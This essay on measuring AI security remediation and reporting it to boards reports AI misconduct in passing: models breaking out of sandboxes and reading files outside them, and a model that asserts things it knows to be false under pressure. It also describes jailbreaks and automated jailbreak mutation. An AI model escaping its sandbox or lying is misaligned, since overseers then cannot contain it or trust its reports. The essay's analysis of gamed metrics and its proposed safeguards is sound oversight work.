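One successful retest is enough for many software patches, but it means little for a rare failure. CalypsoAI's *Closing the Loop* (2025), from a company that sells AI security tools, points out that a model can behave safely 99 times and fail on the hundredth. If a fault occurs 1% of the time, a single retest will miss it 99% of the time, and 100 retests will all miss it 37% of the time. It takes 299 clean attempts to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Common faults are easier to check. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked half the time, so five failed attacks in a row would show that the rate had fallen.

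Repeating the same attack is also a weak test because a filter can learn to recognise that attack and nothing else. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure applies only to the technique they reported. A real attacker might next do what the government testers' automated system did, which was to keep altering a weak jailbreak until it became a universal one. A fair retest would use the original attack, variations on it that the engineers haven't seen, and ordinary requests to check that the filter hasn't started to block them. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier flagged harmless programming requests more often.

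Fixes can also stop working or make something else worse. Engineers call this regression. Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi saw "noticeable slippage" on some harmlessness measures in the next version, though he wasn't worried and suspected that the scoring was often at fault.

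Changing a filter can also bring back a failure that was counted as fixed. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. The change helps users whose harmless requests were being blocked, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. But if a finding was closed only because of a filter, loosening that filter should trigger a retest. If the failure returns, the original remediation clock should resume.

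### Severity without an agreed scale

Mean time to remediate critical findings depends on someone deciding which findings are critical. Microsoft could score the Copilot flaw on the industry's scale for software flaws because the result was an ordinary data leak. For jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the industry has no consensus on how to describe severity objectively.

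The Amazon finding could be at the top of a list of critical findings or left off it, depending on who judges it. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The US government responded with the export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic considered the behaviour a borderline case, since every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

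Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Staff can't lower the result, but they can raise it, for example if no quick mitigation exists or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another finding. CISA's catalogue of exploited software flaws, by contrast, leaves out flaws that have no fix.

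A score on this scale can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Now every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and scores 0. Rescoring is sensible for deciding what to work on today, but it lets an open critical finding drop out of the average for critical findings without being repaired, so the record should keep both the first rating and the current one.

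The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, so it wouldn't apply to what Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, where nobody was trying to misuse the model. Developers use their own judgement for that kind of conduct. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in a sandbox and read files outside it, and Anthropic rated the incident low severity. That rating may well be right, but it excludes the incident from the average time to fix critical findings, however long the behaviour lasts.

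### Remediation time as a measure of AI security

CalypsoAI, now part of F5, calls mean time to remediate "the most direct measure of whether an AI security program can truly keep pace". It argues that red teams now find weaknesses faster than people can fix them, and that finding a weakness protects nobody until someone acts on it. Faster repairs give attackers less time. The argument applies well to the Copilot flaw, which Microsoft knew about for months while the assistant was in use. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said the delay was on the "very high side". A company that counted only completed tests would have missed the delay.

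The average time to fix depends on when a finding counts as fixed. Suppose one organisation had handled the Copilot flaw in 145 days, the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one day and Mythos 5's conduct in the British test. If it counted the Mythos 5 finding as fixed when AISI contained the incident, its average would be 49 days. If it waited for Mythos 5.2, 104 days after the alert, the average would be 83 days. If it kept the finding open because Mythos 5 was still in use, and averaged only closed findings, the average would be 73 days. The strictest rule would therefore give a lower average than the middle one. The five findings in Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be included without dates.

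CalypsoAI proposes software that analyses each weakness, generates a fix and helps deploy it quickly under human oversight. This could be very useful for shortening the time between discovery and first protection. But the fixes a tool can produce in hours are likely to be filters and rules, and CalypsoAI itself says that guardrails block threats in the moment without addressing the underlying weakness. A team under pressure to lower its average remediation time would have good reason to choose a filter every time over the kind of rebuilding that Anthropic undertook.

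## Reporting to the board: OpenAI's safety approvals and the Phoenix veterans' hospital

Directors usually see only the final remediation figure, after managers have decided what counts as a fix. At OpenAI and at a veterans' hospital in Phoenix, people later checked what managers had reported and found that the facts were quite different.

### Advice to directors

Published advice to boards recommends metrics similar to evaluation coverage and MTTR. *8 Questions Boards of Directors Must Ask to Evaluate an AI Strategy*, from the research and consulting firm Gartner, suggests that directors track mean time to detect and remediate, as well as "governance coverage", the percentage of AI uses that have a risk classification. *Board-Level Metrics for Measuring AI Accountability* (2026), from EC-Council, which sells cybersecurity training, recommends counting the exceptions managers have granted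 and how many of those were reviewed.

These measures are easier to score well on than the ones defined here. Gartner's coverage could be 100% while evaluation coverage was zero, because a system can have a risk classification without having been tested. Compliance Podcast Network's *Board KPIs for AI Governance* proposes a "mean time to resolution" but defines it as the median time to containment and recovery. Its closest match to evaluation coverage is the share of AI model changes that went through the approved process, with any untested change escalated.

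Boards want few numbers for practical reasons. *Governance of AI*, by Marks, Abrash and Probst, describes a Deloitte survey of directors and executives in which 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge of AI. Only 17% of boards discussed it at every meeting, and 31% did not have it on the agenda. EC-Council recommends a small, stable set of indicators that directors can compare across the business and act on. That is sensible, but each number then matters more, and a director with ten minutes for the subject is unlikely to ask how it was produced.

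### What OpenAI's directors heard

In 2022 and 2023, new versions of OpenAI's models were supposed to go through a deployment safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. OpenAI's directors sat on a separate board, that of the nonprofit that controlled the company.

The fullest account of what those directors heard comes from a book about OpenAI by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt published in 2025, chief executive Sam Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

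Toner described the problem more generally in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, a May 2024 podcast. She said Altman had on several occasions given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes were working.

Some of this came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at the company, testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board's review, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell didn't think the model had posed a huge risk. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive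 told them, Piedmont Exedra reported.

Toner and McCauley were not neutral witnesses, since both had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and left the board after his return. OpenAI's response relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI, the firm concluded that the directors fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security. The review also found that the directors accurately gave their reasons in their public statement, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid". Both accounts can be true, because a director can think a product is safe and still object to being wrongly told that a committee had approved it.

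The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The lawsuit concerned OpenAI's change from a charity to a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the approvals.

### The coverage figure OpenAI's managers would have reported

No one seems to have given the directors a coverage rate, but Hagey's account has enough detail to calculate one. The table treats safety board approval as a stand-in for a full evaluation and assumes that all three enhancements shipped.

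| Basis for the figure | Releases | Approved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Altman told the directors | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| What Toner learned | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| What Toner learned, plus the India test | 4 | 1 | 25% |

If managers had compiled the figure from the information Altman passed on, it would have been 100%. Expressing the claim as a percentage would have made it look more official without making it more accurate.

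The India test would probably have gone missing for a different reason. Microsoft ran it, so even an honestly compiled list of OpenAI's own launches might have left it out. The directors were poorly placed to notice such a gap, because they couldn't tell that a release was missing from the denominator if they didn't know it had happened. Toner testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

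Even a correct figure would have meant less than it appears to. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, live coverage of the trial, quotes Toner describing the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so an approval from its early months may not have required much testing.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified about another release. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and testified that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. To be safe, she sent the model through the board anyway.

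At the same trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Peters doesn't name the model in Murati's testimony. If it was GPT-4 Turbo, Murati's testimony that the review took place contradicts Molo's claim that there was none. Molo's contention is also weaker evidence than sworn testimony from someone directly involved.

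The disagreement matters a good deal for coverage. Suppose the company made four other high-risk releases that year and evaluated them all.

| What happened to the fifth model | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| It shipped without review, and the record shows this | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
| It shipped without review, and managers recorded it as exempt | 4 ÷ 4 | 100% |
| Murati sent it through the safety board | 5 ÷ 5 | 100% |

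The last two rows look the same on a dashboard. In one, an untested model is in use because of legal advice that nobody gave. In the other, the process worked only because one executive thought to ask a lawyer. Directors would want to know about that near miss too. EC-Council advises boards to treat a fall in reported near misses as a warning, since it often means problems have stopped surfacing.

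Fairly simple records would have exposed the errors. For each release, directors could have asked for the safety board's signed decision, the date when anyone outside the company first used the model, and, for any claimed exemption, a written opinion from the lawyer who gave it. They would have had to get these directly from the safety board and the legal department, because a summary from the chief executive's office could repeat the mistake. Checking three or four releases would have taken an afternoon.

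David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board couldn't accept false statements about safety reviews even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo could prove the facts. There is also a practical reason to care about reviews of low-risk releases, which is how Campbell saw the India release. They let an organisation find out whether people follow its process before a release where a skipped review could be disastrous.

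### Waiting times in Phoenix

The OpenAI directors heard a false statement about a handful of releases, while the false figure in Phoenix came from a reporting system that staff used every day.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. It had set a goal of seeing new patients within 14 days, and waiting times were a factor in managers' bonuses and pay rises. In spring 2014 a retired doctor alleged that the Phoenix hospital was keeping a secret waiting list and that patients on it had died. The department's Inspector General, an independent watchdog, investigated and published interim findings that May.

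Investigators took a sample of 226 new patients and worked out how long each had waited for a first primary care appointment.

| | Official data | Inspector General's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | About 84% |

Most of the 91-day difference came from the time between a patient's request for an appointment and the day staff entered one in the scheduling system. The official wait time did not include that period.

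Replacing an average with the share of cases that meet a deadline solves several problems with MTTR, as software patching shows, but it gave no protection here because both measures used the same false start date. The official data implied that 57% of the sample had been seen on time (second row), when the true share was about 16%.

The sample left out people who had no appointment at all, whose waits were potentially the longest. The Inspector General found about 1,400 of them on the official electronic waiting list and another 1,700 who were waiting but weren't on it, so the official count missed more than half of the known queue. Investigators found the unlisted patients through other records, such as new enrollees' requests for an appointment and printouts from the scheduling system.

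The evidence that the hospital reported false average wait times is stronger than the evidence of their consequences. In the final report in August, the Inspector General described patients harmed by delays, some of whom had died, but could not conclusively say that the lack of timely care had caused the deaths.

### The same moves with AI findings

Each of the Phoenix practices has an equivalent in the tracking of AI findings. A red team can discuss a weakness in a chat channel for weeks before anyone enters it in the tracker, so the clock starts late, as it did in Phoenix. The team can also leave the weakness in a tester's notes and never enter it, just as the 1,700 veterans were never put on the wait list. Unlike the hospital schedulers, AI developers can also lower a finding's severity, much as US agencies can remove the high-impact label from an AI system.

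Suppose an organisation with a 14-day target takes 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days to fix ten critical findings.

| What staff do to the record | Findings counted | Mean | Fixed within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 days | 40% |
| Log every finding 5 days late | 10 | 15 days | 60% |
| Never log the two slowest | 8 | 14 days | 50% |
| Downgrade the three slowest to high severity | 7 | 11 days | 57% |
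| Log late, omit the two slowest and downgrade the third-slowest | 7 | 6 days | 86% |

Nobody works any faster in any of the rows, yet the change in the last row would take the organisation from well short of its target to comfortably inside it. On a chart, this would look like a successful safety programme. The change is also too large to blame on random variation in averages of a few findings, so a board that had learned to distrust small movements would be more inclined to believe it.

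Each of these steps can look reasonable at the time. A tester may want to reproduce a failure before logging it, and a second look at severity often does justify a lower rating. People can usually meet a target without inventing anything, by settling doubtful cases in the direction that helps.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Staff have little reason to record a waiting time wrongly until someone's pay depends on it. A manager can then improve the number by doing the work faster or by changing what gets recorded, and changing the record is usually much easier. Schedulers at Phoenix, for example, could choose which date to enter but couldn't hire more doctors.

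The pressure extended beyond Phoenix. In a nationwide audit that June, the department found that 13% of the scheduling staff it interviewed had been told to enter a different date from the one the patient had asked for. It also concluded that the 14-day target could not have been met with the appointments available. When staff cannot meet a target honestly, false records are very likely.

### Whether to drop the targets

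A natural reply is that nothing gets fixed without targets. Repairs compete with new products for the same engineers, and work without a deadline tends to be put off. Health care also provides decent evidence for this. In the early 2000s the English government set maximum waiting times for hospital treatment and threatened the jobs of managers who missed them. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which didn't use such threats, and found that long waits fell more in England.

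The Phoenix case is a stronger argument against tying pay to a target when the same managers control the records than against having targets at all. In June 2014 the Department of Veterans Affairs removed the 14-day goal from its employees' performance contracts but went on measuring and publishing waiting times. An AI developer could similarly keep a deadline for each critical finding, so that engineers know what comes first, and leave average remediation time out of bonuses. This would weaken the incentive for managers who respond mainly to money. If the board wants to keep that incentive, it needs someone other than those managers to record the remediation times.

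### Safeguards and what they cost

The most useful change is to take logging away from the people whose performance the number measures. Test software can automatically record each failure and its date in the tracker, and outside red teams can enter their own findings. Changes of severity should need a second person's approval, and the tracker should keep the old rating. These changes would have dealt with most of what went wrong in Phoenix, but sorting the entries is tedious. Automatic logging might produce 200 entries for every 5 real critical findings, which would take 50 hours to sort at 15 minutes each. Testers may also avoid recording tentative suspicions if each one formally starts the count of remediation time.

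Sample audits catch what automatic logging misses, but only if the auditor starts from records outside the tracker. Checking closed findings in the tracker would not have turned up the 1,700 patients. For AI releases, the auditor could start from red-team notes, customer complaints or records of when each model first received outside traffic, and check that each item has an entry with the right date. If staff had logged 20% of findings late, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one. If the share were 5%, the chance would drop to 64%, and the auditor would need a sample of 59 to raise it to 95%. Few organisations have that many critical findings in a year, so most may as well check them all. Most of the expense is in finding auditors who understand the tests and don't report to the managers they're checking.

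Putting raw counts next to percentages takes almost no effort. A director who sees "Coverage 100% (3 of 3)" may ask whether the company really made only three high-risk releases, and one who sees critical findings fall from ten to seven may ask what happened to the other three. Counts can't reveal a release that nobody recorded, though, and they give directors more figures to absorb. EC-Council suggests looking for sudden improvements without matching evidence from operations, which is easier with the counts.

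For more detailed reporting, a board could receive two lists. One would name every high-risk release that shipped under a waiver or an exemption, with the person who approved it. The other would give the five oldest open critical findings and the reason each is still open. If OpenAI's directors had received the first list, the claimed exemption in Murati's testimony would have needed a lawyer's name beside it, and Kwon could have objected. The list would also make exceptions visible, and EC-Council argues that boards should worry more about silent exceptions than visible ones.

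Reporting unfixed weaknesses and waivers to the board also creates risks. The report would help an attacker and could be used against the company in a lawsuit, so the company has to limit who holds copies. If directors treat every waiver as a failure, managers will stop requesting waivers and find reasons why the rules don't apply, as US agencies seem to have done. The directors' reaction to the first honest report therefore strongly affects whether they keep getting honest reports.
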